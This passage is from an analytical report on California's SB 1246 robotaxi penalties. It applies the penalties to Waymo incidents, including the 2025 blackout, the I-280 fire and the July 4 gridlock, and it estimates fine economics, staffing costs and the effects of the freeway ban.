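Another seven incidents involved the city's Muni transit vehicles. One vehicle was delayed for 41 minutes, a minute longer than the ambulance, but the $10,000 penalty wouldn't have applied to that delay.

### Does a call on hold count as a request?

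The Grant Avenue case may depend on this. A dispatcher called at 5:43 to have the vehicle removed, was on hold by 5:45, and was still on hold at 5:53, so perhaps nobody at Waymo had heard the request by then.

A company could argue that it hasn't received a request until someone hears it. The hotline handles many kinds of calls, so staff can't know before answering that a fire captain needs a technician at Grant and Sacramento. This is the more literal reading of SB 1246, which starts the clock when an official requests a technician, not when the official calls.

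The city would have a good answer, however. Under the existing law on vehicles' voice devices, as reproduced by FindLaw, an official must be able to reach a person within 30 seconds "after making a request through the device". The request there comes before anyone answers, which suggests that legislators didn't think a request required a person on the other end. The comparison isn't perfect, because that request is to talk to someone. Under the literal reading, a company would also benefit from breaking the 30-second limit on answering hotline calls. If it left a dispatcher on hold for 45 minutes, it would have 75 minutes from the start of the call before the penalty could apply.

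A court would probably side with the city, at least if the dispatcher called specifically to get a technician. But the Legislature could have avoided the question by starting the clock when the official places the call. Until a court decides, a firefighter at the scene should also make the request through the vehicle's voice device, in case someone answers there first.

### How large the fine could have been

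The city's three recorded cases suggest a penalty of $0 to $20,000. Broader assumptions give much larger totals, all calculated at the maximum of $10,000 per vehicle.

| Assumption | Qualifying obstructions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Every hotline call led to one | 31 | $310,000 |
| Every vehicle that someone moved was one (rounded down to 60) | 60 | $600,000 |
| Every stop was one | 1,593 | $15.93 million |

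The penalty is charged per vehicle, so it could have reached the last total only if a court fined the same vehicle for several separate obstructions. Otherwise, fining all 829 vehicles in the area would have produced $8.29 million. Few of the stops could have met the penalty's other conditions. Dispatchers made only 31 calls, and the fire department received 801 calls for service citywide in 24 hours, about half the number of stops.

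The $600,000 figure is more plausible, because a vehicle that needed a tow truck had probably been there for a while. But some of these vehicles were parked out of the way, and the city has linked only a few to a blocked crew. The figure could also leave out a vehicle that blocked a fire engine for 40 minutes and then drove off without a tow.

Even $310,000 is probably too high. At least one of the 31 calls was a repeat, because staff called twice about the ambulance, and dispatchers who gave up on hold presumably tried again. Other calls may have been about vehicles blocking buses or ordinary traffic. The total could also be higher, because one call could have covered several vehicles and firefighters may have made requests through the vehicles' voice devices. But to support the $310,000 figure, the city would have had to prove 31 separate obstructions, and its published records don't contain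 a start and end time for any of them.

Waymo may have some of the missing facts. Its logs should record when each vehicle stopped and moved, and its hotline records might show what callers asked for. But a city attorney might have to sue before seeing these records, without knowing how many vehicles qualified for the penalty.

Waymo could also have asked a judge for a smaller fine. It called the blackout a "novel challenge", and PG&E's power failure was clearly outside its control. The city replied that outages and earthquakes are certain to happen and that companies should plan for them. The city has the better argument, because Waymo decided how often its vehicles would ask for confirmation and how many people would answer. The unanswered hotline would be especially hard to excuse after the same problem in June.

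### What the duties on fleetwide failures would have added

SB 1246 would have required Waymo to move vehicles within 30 minutes that evening. The blackout would probably also have counted as a fleetwide failure, so the company would have had to tell the city's dispatchers immediately where its vehicles were. Waymo might have argued that its software was working as designed, but the law covers fleetwide emergencies as well as system failures.

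Such a notice could have helped the crews more than the $10,000 penalty. If Waymo had sent the locations of its stuck vehicles at 5 p.m., when the backlog began, dispatchers would have had them 14 minutes before they sent the ambulance and 32 minutes before the Grant Avenue fire. Dispatchers might then have chosen routes around the blocked streets. A live map would have been far more useful than a single message, because a robotaxi waiting at one corner at 5:00 could have been gone by 5:10, with another stuck two blocks away.

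The duty to send technicians would have changed less, since Waymo did send staff and tow trucks to dozens of vehicles, but a penalty would have depended on how soon they set out. If Waymo sent nobody when the ambulance crew called at 5:28, the city could have sought the $5,000 penalty for failing to dispatch a technician immediately, even if the ambulance got free at 5:57.

If Waymo was also late in sending someone to each of the 62 vehicles that its staff and tow trucks retrieved, and a court counted each delay as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $310,000. Some of those vehicles were safely parked and didn't need anyone urgently, so the total would be lower, but it could still have exceeded the $20,000 that the city might have won under the 30-minute rule.

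## The Redwood City grass fire and the July 4 gridlock measured against the penalty

In August 2025 a Highway Patrol officer spent about 30 minutes getting a stranded Waymo away from a grass fire near Redwood City. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in San Francisco's holiday traffic, some of them for hours. Neither incident would likely have led to a $10,000 penalty under SB 1246. No account of the fire mentions a request for a technician, and no account of July 4 identifies an emergency crew that a Waymo blocked.

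### The grass fire on Interstate 280

The fire started just before 5 p.m. on August 30, when a car burned beside the northbound lanes of Interstate 280 in Woodside. Flames jumped the highway and closed it in both directions. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that Highway Patrol officers led stranded southbound drivers the wrong way to the nearest exit. One of the vehicles was a Waymo with a passenger in the back seat, and at first it tried to keep going south.

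Waymo's remote assistants couldn't get the robotaxi out, according to *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*, Briefly's summary of a TechCrunch investigation. One of them called 911 and told the dispatcher, "Unfortunately our car is not able to turn around," in a recording quoted in The Verge Today's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters*. The worker wanted officers to drive the vehicle away and find the passenger another ride.

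The Almanac reports a call in the other direction, with an officer phoning Waymo's dispatch and getting permission to drive the car. Both calls probably happened, the 911 call first, but neither account gives times. The officer drove the Waymo back up the freeway and left it in a park-and-ride lot at Edgewood Road. Waymo later arranged a private tow.

It is also unclear what took 30 minutes. Senator Dave Cortese, whose office used the incident to promote SB 1246, said the officer took approximately 30 minutes to "access and move the vehicle." According to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news digest, the officer spent all 30 minutes relocating the vehicle. If the digest is right, the Waymo had been stuck for some time before the 30 minutes began.

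### Would the officer's 30 minutes have counted?

The penalty almost certainly would not have applied. Only an official's request for a technician starts the 30-minute clock, and in this case Waymo asked the officials for help. The officer's own call to Waymo doesn't seem to have started the clock either, since he apparently wanted permission to drive.

If he had asked for a technician in that call and then moved the vehicle himself, a lawsuit would depend on a minute or two that nobody seems to have recorded, because the figure is "approximately 30" minutes.

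The two sides could also disagree about when the interference ended. Waymo would say it ended when the vehicle pulled away. But an officer driving a robotaxi to a parking lot isn't directing traffic away from a fire, and SB 1246 covers vehicles that "otherwise interfere" as well as those that obstruct. On that reading, the interference would last until he parked.

The penalty also requires that the vehicle be operating as a commercial vehicle, and it is unclear whether the Waymo was. Waymo told The Almanac that it had no ride-hailing service in that area, but didn't say whether the passenger was an employee. If the trip was an employee's test ride, the penalty might not apply even after two hours. If a court did impose one, the money would go to Woodside or San Mateo County, whichever had sued, not to the Highway Patrol.

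### Does the law reward leaving the job to the police?

The $10,000 penalty gives companies some incentive to rely on police to move their vehicles. If one company's technician clears a road after 25 minutes, and a police officer clears another company's vehicle in the same time, neither company owes the penalty, but only the first has paid for a technician.

The $5,000 penalty for not dispatching a technician is supposed to prevent this, and Waymo knew its vehicle was stuck before it called 911. But because the law sets no arrival deadline, a company could send a technician from an hour away, call 911, and reasonably expect an officer to move the vehicle before the technician arrives.

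Still, the officer was the right person to move this vehicle, because he was already there and a technician would have had to get through a closed freeway with fire on both sides. A law that charged companies more whenever the police took over might make them slower to give permission. Billing them for the officer's time would be fairer, though the bill would be small.

TechCrunch found at least six cases in which first responders took control of a Waymo and moved it, even though the company has its own roadside assistance team. This limits the penalty more than its wording suggests, because the worse a blockage is, the harder people at the scene will try to end it, and they can usually drive a Waymo. The vehicles most likely to stay for more than 30 minutes are those that responders can't drive, such as a Zoox with no connection, and those whose blockage isn't urgent enough for responders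 to move them.

That does give companies one good incentive. An operator whose vehicles a firefighter can take over in a minute will rarely face the penalty, so the law indirectly encourages the manual override that firefighters wanted and didn't get. (A repeat of this incident on a freeway is unlikely for now, because California regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, as Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reported.)

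### What happened on July 4

Three days after the DMV's new rules took effect, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* cites drivers in the Marina District who said they were at a standstill past 1:30 a.m.

Nobody has published a total for the Waymos that stopped. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens in the Presidio, the park at the south end of the bridge, while one witness there saw about 20. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reported that more than 30 blocked the show's only parking area for hours. Waymo said there were "several". These figures may all be right, since they describe different places and Waymo may not have counted vehicles that were only waiting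 in traffic.

The durations are just as imprecise. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) cites the New York Times as reporting that some people were stuck behind Waymos for over three hours. That is how long people waited, and in traffic that bad they might have waited nearly as long behind ordinary cars.

Waymo's first quarterly report to the DMV under the new rules should contain better figures. But according to The Next Web (2026), some Waymos drove off by themselves once the traffic cleared, and the report may leave those out because nobody had to retrieve them.

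Waymo blamed severe congestion, the number of travelers and unplanned road closures. In his letter to the state, Lurie wrote that Waymos were struggling with traffic and pedestrians before the fireworks began, which conflicts with part of Waymo's explanation. By the end of the show, he wrote, they had stopped in travel lanes, blocked key streets and trapped the city's Muni shuttles. Some then ran out of power while idling and needed a tow.

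Many people in the area also lost cell service. Philip Koopman told ABC7 that a vehicle without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 vehicles at once. That plausibly explains some of the stops, but Waymo hasn't confirmed it.

### Did the Waymos block an emergency crew?

The only evidence is a second-hand account in Benzinga, which relayed a newspaper report that the stalled vehicles hindered emergency vehicle routes. Benzinga named no crew, street or time. Its description could mean that an ambulance took a different road because of a line of Waymos, or that the cars obstructed a route no ambulance needed that night.

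As far as anyone has shown, the 30 vehicles in the parking area blocked only parking. The $10,000 penalty applies only when a vehicle blocks first responders, so the hours they spent there don't matter. If each had blocked responders at a separate emergency for more than 30 minutes after a request, the maximum penalty would have been $300,000.

The gridlock itself would be hard to call an emergency, because heavy traffic after a fireworks show is neither sudden nor unexpected. The city could make a better argument that police officers directing the crowd home were carrying out a law enforcement operation. It might have a case if a Waymo sat in an intersection that an officer was trying to clear. It would still need a request for a technician, and none of the coverage mentions one.

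Lost cell service could have made that request difficult, because the outage that strands a vehicle may also disable its voice device. An officer could radio a dispatcher, who could call the hotline from outside the affected area. Police and fire departments should probably plan to do this at any large event.

### When traffic also traps the technician

Help eventually got through. ABC7 reported that Waymo worked with officials to clear the vehicles, and UnderscoreSF (2026) reported that parking officials organized some of the towing. None of the coverage gives departure or arrival times for technicians or tow trucks, so it's impossible to tell whether anyone could have met a 30-minute limit.

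By a rough calculation, whether a technician can reach a robotaxi within 30 minutes may depend on how they travel. In traffic crawling at 2 miles an hour, a van covers one mile in that time. A person walking at 3 miles an hour covers a mile and a half, and a cyclist at 10 miles an hour could cover five. A technician on a bicycle could reach most of the area in time, get into a Waymo and pull it onto a curb or into a driveway to let a fire engine past. But a cyclist can't tow a vehicle with a dead battery, and a tow truck would be in the same traffic as the van.

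Under SB 1246, Waymo could ask a judge to reduce the penalty because the traffic was beyond its reasonable control. It would have had a good case on I-280, since nobody can predict which stretch of freeway will burn. Its case for July 4 would be much weaker, because the city sponsored the show and had set up pick-up and drop-off points for ride services, and closing a bridge to launch fireworks from it takes planning. Before the crowds came, Waymo could have kept most of its vehicles out of the Presidio, charged the rest enough for a long wait, and stationed technicians nearby.

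Waymo's argument is stronger for closures that really were unplanned than for congestion that its own vehicles helped cause. It's hard to tell how much of the congestion they caused, because 100,000 people leaving at once would have jammed the waterfront even without robotaxis.

Sam Gebler, who leads the city's firefighters' union, told KQED that the vehicles can make a jam worse. They sometimes travel in a long line, and when the first one doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights." A technician at the back of the line can't do much until someone moves the front vehicle, so sending one person to that vehicle may matter more than sending several quickly.

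### How long past blockages lasted

San Francisco's older records don't show how often a blockage lasted more than 30 minutes. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp et al., 2023), an August presentation to the CPUC, gave the city's count of almost 600 reported AV incidents since driverless service began and about 50 written fire department reports of interference that year. The fire department reports covered near misses and vehicles driving into emergency scenes as well as stops. Incidents had lasted from "minutes to hours", but the presentation didn't include the number of long incidents that involved a crew. Cruise, which was still operating then, kept its response times confidential.

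The duration is known for a few individual cases. SFist (2025) quoted a fire department report from June 7, 2023 about a Waymo blocking an engine in North Beach. Crew members reached an employee remotely, but it took more than eight minutes to get the vehicle into manual mode.

| Incident | Recorded duration | What it measures | More than 30 minutes after a request for a technician? |
|---|---|---|---|
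| North Beach fire engine, June 2023 | Over 8 minutes | Getting the vehicle into manual mode | Probably not |
| Interstate 280 fire, August 2025 | About 30 minutes | An officer getting in and moving it, or only moving it | No known request |
| San Francisco ambulance, December 2025 blackout | 40 minutes | Delay to the ambulance | Possibly |
| July 4 gridlock, 2026 | Hours | Vehicles stuck in a parking area | No known request or blocked crew |

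These incidents are too few to estimate a rate, and they aren't a random sample, since reporters hear about long and strange incidents more often than about a crew that lost four minutes. Even with that bias, only the ambulance case has a real chance of qualifying for the penalty.

### Short delays

The North Beach engine waited little more than a quarter of the time SB 1246 allows. Nicholson and colleagues told the CPUC that a fire can double in size in one minute. A fire won't grow that fast for long, but three minutes at that rate would make it eight times as large. When asked how quickly companies should clear an AV that was blocking first responders, the city answered that such disruptions "should be avoided or resolved immediately."

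A Waymo also blocked an ambulance responding to a shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. The car was making a U-turn when the ambulance arrived, then kept starting and stopping while bystanders shouted at it, according to The Machine Herald. A police officer had to talk to Waymo through the car's speakers to get it moved. Local officials said the delay didn't affect any patient. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports told Axios that blocking an ambulance in a mass-casualty response was "an unacceptable operational failure". Under California's law, Waymo would have paid no penalty, since a technician could hardly have set out before the incident was over.

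Ordinary traffic law covers delays this short. Drivers in California must yield to an emergency vehicle with its lights and siren on, and they may not stop within 15 feet of a fire station driveway or drive over a fire hose. In 2023 a human driver who failed to yield faced a $490 fine and a point on their license. A robotaxi that does the same can now get a notice of noncompliance, which has no set fine.

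## What the fine costs an operator compared with more staff

Keeping one technician on duty around the clock for a year costs about as much as 44 maximum fines of $10,000 each under the 30-minute rule. The December 2025 blackout could have led to at most two such fines. On financial grounds alone, the penalty is far too small to justify a permanent technician, though it can justify an expensive tow or extra staff on a busy night.

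### The basic calculation

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and money in other ways. In this theory, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits. Becker meant it to cover traffic violations and white-collar offenses as well as robbery, so it suits a company whose robotaxi blocks first responders.

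For the 30-minute penalty, the calculation has three parts:

expected fines = qualifying obstructions × chance that a city sues and wins × $10,000

If a company's vehicles caused 20 qualifying obstructions in a year and cities won penalties for one in four, the company would expect to pay $50,000. On this reasoning, it should add a technician only if that would reduce its fines by more than the technician costs.

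A year has 8,760 hours, so filling one post day and night takes four or five full-time employees. At $50 an hour, including benefits and overhead, that comes to $438,000 a year. The $50 is an assumption, because we found no figure for what Waymo pays its technicians. The table shows how many qualifying obstructions one post would have to prevent each year to pay for itself at $25, $50 and $75 an hour.

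| Cost per hour | Cost of one post per year | City always wins | Wins 1 in 2 | Wins 1 in 4 | Wins 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $219,000 | 22 | 44 | 88 | 219 |
| $50 | $438,000 | 44 | 88 | 176 | 438 |
| $75 | $657,000 | 66 | 132 | 263 | 657 |

The first column of results is unrealistic because cities won't sue over every blockage or win every case. If judges awarded an average of $5,000 instead of the maximum, all the obstruction counts in the table would double.

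Even if all 31 of the San Francisco Fire Department's internal reports had described qualifying obstructions by Waymo in a single year, and the city had won the maximum penalty for each, the company would have owed $310,000. That is less than the cost of staffing one post at $50 an hour.

Becker also mentioned a common view among people with judicial experience that raising the chance of conviction deters more than raising the punishment. In the simple calculation, doubling either one doubles the expected fine. Although a city can't change the $10,000 maximum, it can change its chance of winning. If better records raised that chance from one in ten to one in two, the expected fine would be five times as large.

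### What $10,000 can pay for

A year-round post is an expensive way to prevent a few long blockages, and an operator has cheaper options. Suppose a fire captain asks for a technician, the operator's nearest one is 45 minutes away, and a local tow company offers to come at once for $800. If waiting for the technician carries a one in four chance of a $10,000 fine, it costs the operator $2,500 on average, so the tow is cheaper. The tow would still be cheaper if the chance were one in ten, since waiting would then cost $1,000 on average.

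Extra staff are also easier to justify on nights when trouble is predictable. Twenty extra technicians on an eight-hour shift for the July 4 fireworks would cost $8,000 at $50 an hour. With a one in four chance of enforcement, they would have to prevent four qualifying obstructions to pay for themselves. That is still a lot for one evening, given that nobody has identified a blocked crew on July 4, 2026, but it is far more plausible than the 176 that a permanent post would have to prevent.

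The CPUC has cleared Waymo to operate in 18 counties. One permanent post in each would cost $7.9 million a year, as much as nearly 790 maximum fines. In a rural county with few robotaxis, a company that cared only about money would pay the occasional fine instead of staffing a post. The penalty is therefore weakest where a technician is likely to be furthest away.

Hiring more technicians makes more financial sense as fleets grow. If the number of robotaxis in a city doubled and each got stuck as often as before, a technician stationed there could prevent about twice as many blockages for the same wages, at least until the calls began to overlap. Waymo's densest markets may eventually justify more technicians, although most of the savings would probably come from avoiding ordinary towing and lost rides rather than fines.

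### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can also backfire. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay after closing time. For four weeks they only counted late parents. Then they introduced a fine of 10 shekels (a few dollars) per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late, and kept it for twelve weeks. This timetable comes from their 1998 draft.

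Late pickups roughly doubled after the fine began and did not fall when the researchers removed it. One explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but now felt they were paying for the teacher's time. Another is that they hadn't known what would happen if they were late too often until the center set a fine and they could see that it was low.

The second explanation is more worrying for SB 1246. A robotaxi company today can't be sure how a city or a regulator will respond to a blocked ambulance, which gives it a reason to hurry. After July 2028, a manager could predict that the city's response would be a fine of at most $10,000, plus $5,000 if the company didn't dispatch anyone in time.

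The comparison with the day-care fine is limited. Parents just paid the fine, whereas a robotaxi company would have to defend itself in court, where a judge must consider whether it has done this before. The DMV can also restrict the company's permit, and the day-care centers in the experiment had no comparable threat. A company presumably weighs costs already, so a fine would replace less guilt than it did in parents. The penalty would look most like a price if cities began routinely settling claims for a fixed sum, which would be convenient for cities and companies but bad for ambulance crews.

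### How many people Waymo has on duty

The drafts of SB 1246 would have regulated staffing directly by setting a ratio of remote workers to vehicles. The best figures for judging that ratio come from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles as of February 17, 2026, or about one for every 43 vehicles. Small's article about the July 4 gridlock put the fleet at nearly 4,000. If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty by then, each was covering about 57 vehicles, but no newer staff count has turned up.

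The 3,000 vehicles were spread over several states. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a January filing with the CPUC, reports more than 450,000 paid trips a week in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas. For California alone, it gives only "millions of rides each quarter". A rate of 450,000 trips a week is about 5.9 million a quarter, so even two million in California would be about a third of the total.

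Waymo doesn't say how many vehicles are on the road at once, but its mileage allows a rough estimate. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week in February. At an average of 15 miles an hour, including stops, that takes about 267,000 hours a week, so nearly 1,600 vehicles were on the road at once on average, or about 23 for each assistant. At 20 miles an hour, the figure falls to 17 per assistant. Both ratios would be higher on a Saturday evening and lower at four in the morning.

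In a statement included in the Assembly Committee on Transportation analysis, Senator Cortese complained that remote staff are responsible for "dozens of vehicles at a time". That is accurate for the whole fleet but slightly high if only the vehicles being driven are counted.

Only some of the 70 could do much for a blocked fire engine. Waymo's Event Response Team, which deals with crashes and emergency responders, is included in the total and works entirely in the United States. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), this team also coordinates towing. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that no other remote staff could move a stopped vehicle. (Waymo says its staff never steer, so "move" presumably means giving the vehicle an instruction that it carries out itself.)

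About half of the assistants on duty were in the United States, in Arizona and Michigan, so the Event Response Team, which covered every city Waymo served, can't have had more than about 35 people working at once.

### What the 1 to 5 ratio would have cost

The ratio stayed in the bill until June 22, and its cost would have depended heavily on which vehicles a court counted. The table assumes that half of Waymo's 3,000 vehicles were in California, half of those were on the road on average, and half of the 70 assistants already served the state.

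| Vehicles counted | Assistants required | Added to current staff | Yearly cost at $25 an hour | Yearly cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 on the road in California | 150 | 115 | $25 million | $50 million |
| All 1,500 in California | 300 | 265 | $58 million | $116 million |
| All 3,000, if Waymo used the ratio everywhere | 600 | 530 | $116 million | $232 million |

These totals leave out the cost of replacing the assistants in the Philippines with workers in the United States, as the draft would have required. Moving the work would have made the connection slightly faster. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for those abroad.

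No revenue figure for Waymo was found either, so this estimate assumes an average fare of $20. At a million trips a month, roughly the level California had reached by September 2025, Waymo would collect $240 million a year in fares in the state. If staff cost $50 an hour, the cheapest version of the staffing ratio would have cost about a fifth of that, and the version covering every California vehicle nearly half.

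A maximum fine would take 500 fares to cover, which Waymo's California riders would pay in about 22 minutes. Spread over a month's trips, one fine comes to a cent per ride. A company that makes a $2 profit on each ride would need 5,000 rides to earn the money back, which is still less than four hours of business for Waymo in California. It isn't surprising that AVIA objected to the ratio but told legislators in July that it accepted the penalty.

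The ratio might have had less effect than these costs suggest, however, because the draft's penalty for breaking it was only $5,000. If a court had counted each day of understaffing as one violation, a company that ignored the ratio all year would have owed $1.8 million, while complying would have cost at least $25 million. A company that considered only money would have paid the fines, unless courts had counted each missing assistant separately or the state had threatened its permit.

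### The study behind the ratio

The Assembly Transportation Committee relied on an experiment in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) by Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University in England. They asked 24 people to watch between three and nine simulated AVs driving around suburban Coventry. The participants had to spot any vehicle that needed help and assign it to another person who would, in theory, take over.

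In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), each participant did four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine vehicles, on a 50-inch screen divided into video feeds. A timer showed how long each vehicle had been stationary, and a short message gave the reason, such as a traffic light. Most stops were harmless, but about once every ten minutes each vehicle had a harder one, lasting 51 seconds on average, in which it sent a request for help, failed to move when the light turned green, or stopped without explanation.

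Within the range of five to seven vehicles that the committee cited, participants were most aware of what was happening when they watched five. They made more than half of their unnecessary calls for help while a vehicle was picking up or dropping off a passenger, and they were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle sat still. Even so, they mostly did what the vehicle's message suggested, sending help 92% of the time when the message requested help.

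The results for nine vehicles are less clear. The study's abstract says people could handle nine for a while without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's press release *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) says performance "dropped considerably" at nine. Both may be true if the drop was visible but too small to be statistically significant with 24 people.

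This is decent evidence about watching screens for a quarter of an hour, but much weaker evidence about staffing a robotaxi company. The participants were experienced drivers with little practice at monitoring. A professional might manage more vehicles, or fewer by the seventh hour of a shift. The participants also never had to solve a problem, whereas an assistant who spends three minutes guiding one vehicle around a fire hose can't watch the other four during that time.

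The rate of trouble was also much higher than Waymo's can be on an ordinary day. If each of 1,600 moving vehicles needed help once every ten minutes, Waymo's 70 assistants would receive 160 requests a minute, and each would have about 26 seconds to deal with one. Waymo could hardly run its service that way, so its vehicles almost certainly need help less often. One person can therefore cover more of them, until something like a blackout leaves hundreds needing help at once.

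In February, Senator Markey's office (2026) sent seven operators 14 questions, including one about how often humans intervene. Waymo's figures from the same month cover staff, vehicles, miles and rides, but not how often its vehicles request help. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether one assistant for every 43 vehicles is reckless or generous.

### Which penalty reaches remote assistants

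The $10,000 penalty mainly gives operators a reason to get technicians to stuck vehicles faster, because a remote assistant has usually tried and failed to free the vehicle by the time an official asks for a technician. Stationing technicians closer to where the vehicles drive would help in nearly all of these cases. Hiring more remote assistants would help only when the first assistant was slow to answer or the vehicle could still follow advice.

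The $5,000 penalty for not dispatching a technician immediately may do more to encourage remote staffing, because someone has to notice the problem and send the technician. At Waymo that would presumably be the Event Response Team, since it already arranges towing. If everyone on the team is busy, even a nearby technician could leave late.

Sending someone is also cheap compared with the penalty for not doing so. Two hours of a technician's time costs $100 at $50 an hour, so a 2% chance of a $5,000 penalty is enough to justify the trip. Avoiding the 30-minute penalty can cost more, because the operator may have to pay for many idle hours to keep a technician close enough to respond in time.

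Savings from avoided dispatches could even cover the cost of more remote assistants. If a company obeyed the law and sent a technician to every stuck vehicle, each trip it avoided would save about $100. An extra assistant post costing $438,000 a year would pay for itself by freeing 12 vehicles a day before a technician had to set out. A fleet of 1,500 might well have that many preventable trips, and the DMV's quarterly reports on immobilized vehicles should eventually give some indication of the number.

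How much an operator saves by hiring more remote assistants depends on how courts interpret "immobilized". If a vehicle isn't immobilized until a remote assistant has tried and failed to get it moving, the company can save money by answering faster. If a vehicle counts as immobilized as soon as it stops and signals for help, the company has to send a technician anyway, and a quick answer saves only the rest of the technician's trip. This stricter reading would get technicians moving earlier but give the company less reason to hire assistants.

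The company could also fix the problem with software, as Waymo tried to do after the blackout. One change applies to the whole fleet, and the company doesn't have to hire another employee for every few vehicles.

### What the calculation leaves out

A company that is sued pays its own lawyers whether it wins or loses. Defending one case could easily cost more than $10,000, so the company's expected cost depends on how likely a city is to sue as well as how likely the city is to win.

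Injury claims could cost an operator far more than the fine. SB 1246 gives a patient no right to the penalty, but ordinary negligence law still applies. Under California's Evidence Code, courts can presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, so a failure to send a technician might help a patient's case. The patient would still have to show that the delay caused the harm, which is hard when they were already seriously ill. But if a long blockage carried even a 1% chance of a $5 million judgment, it would cost the company an average of $50,000, or five times the maximum fine.

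Insurance may reduce what a wrongful death suit costs the company, and some of the risk of such a suit exists without SB 1246. If that risk doesn't change a company's behavior, another $10,000 in fines is unlikely to. The law could still make these suits easier to prove, because operators will have to keep records of when technicians were sent and when they arrived.

The cost of bad publicity is harder to estimate. If 1% of Waymo's riders stayed away for a week after seeing a video of a trapped ambulance, the company would lose about 4,000 rides, or $80,000 at $20 each. Riders seem forgiving, though. Five weeks after the blackout, Waymo was still providing more than 450,000 paid trips a week. Bad publicity probably matters more for its effect on the officials who decide where the company may operate.

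Repeated violations raise the likely fine but not the maximum. A first offense might cost $3,000 and a fifth the full $10,000, which is also the most a fiftieth could cost. A company with many blockages would pay more in total, but its fine for each one would soon stop rising. Doubling the maximum after a certain number of violations would have addressed this and made the penalty harder to treat as a routine expense.

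The DMV's published statistics on response times will include slow responses that didn't block first responders, which the fine doesn't cover. A company that averages 50 minutes would face questions if a competitor averaged 20. But the public will have no company to compare Waymo with unless another has CPUC clearance for commercial service by the time the first reports come out.

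## What permit restrictions and federal pressure have changed

In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, and within a week the company had stopped freeway trips nationwide. San Francisco fined Waymo nearly $1 million for parking violations between January 2025 and July 2026, yet the company was getting tickets faster at the end of that period than at the start. Neither case involved a robotaxi blocking first responders, but together they suggest that losing part of a permit changes an operator's behavior much more than a fine it can easily afford.

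### The freeway order

In the Phoenix area, Waymo vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19, according to The Washington Times (2026). An internal Waymo committee reviewed these events and restricted freeway driving in the city while the company worked on a fix, American Bazaar (2026) reported. On May 18, seven Waymos drove between lane closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company paused freeway trips in several markets that week.

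In June, Waymo recalled all 3,871 robotaxis that used its fifth-generation driving system. A robotaxi recall is often a software update, so the vehicles can stay in service. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the vehicles sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The robotaxis returned to freeways in late July. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, wrote that the new software was supposed to handle emergency road closures as well as construction.

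Despite the fix, Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes two recent events that the DMV singled out. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explained that in a traffic break, patrol cars zigzag slowly across every lane with their lights on so that crews further ahead can clear debris or a crash. A robotaxi that gets past them could reach people who think the road is empty.

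Waymo updated its software on November 6 to keep its vehicles away from closed lanes. On November 9, three more vehicles drove into lanes coned off for construction, according to the federal recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The DMV's order took effect on November 11.

The order bars Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. It has no end date, and Waymo must show the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action before it can return to freeways. It can still drive on surface streets. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, he added that the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed incidents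 in May. It's unclear whether the DMV or Waymo imposed those earlier restrictions.

Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the state to resume freeway trips. On November 19 it filed two recalls, which seem to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. On November 30 it was still working on the remedy for closed lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The DMV's order is presumably still in force, since no report that it has been lifted has turned up as of early December.

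Nobody has published what the order costs Waymo. The local site Focal News reported in *California DMV Suspends Waymo Freeway Service, Citing 'Imminent Hazard'* (2026) that the order also rules out trips to San Francisco's airport, which would be a valuable market to lose. If Waymo lost only 2% of its roughly one million California trips a month, at the $20 average fare assumed earlier, it would lose $400,000 a month in fares, equal to 40 maximum fines under the 30-minute rule.

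The threat to growth may matter more than fines. In October, Waymo announced plans to expand from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 in 14 months. A $10,000 fine would have little effect on a company with that plan, but a regulator that doubts its fixes could hold up the expansion by capping its fleet.

### The federal warning of July 2026

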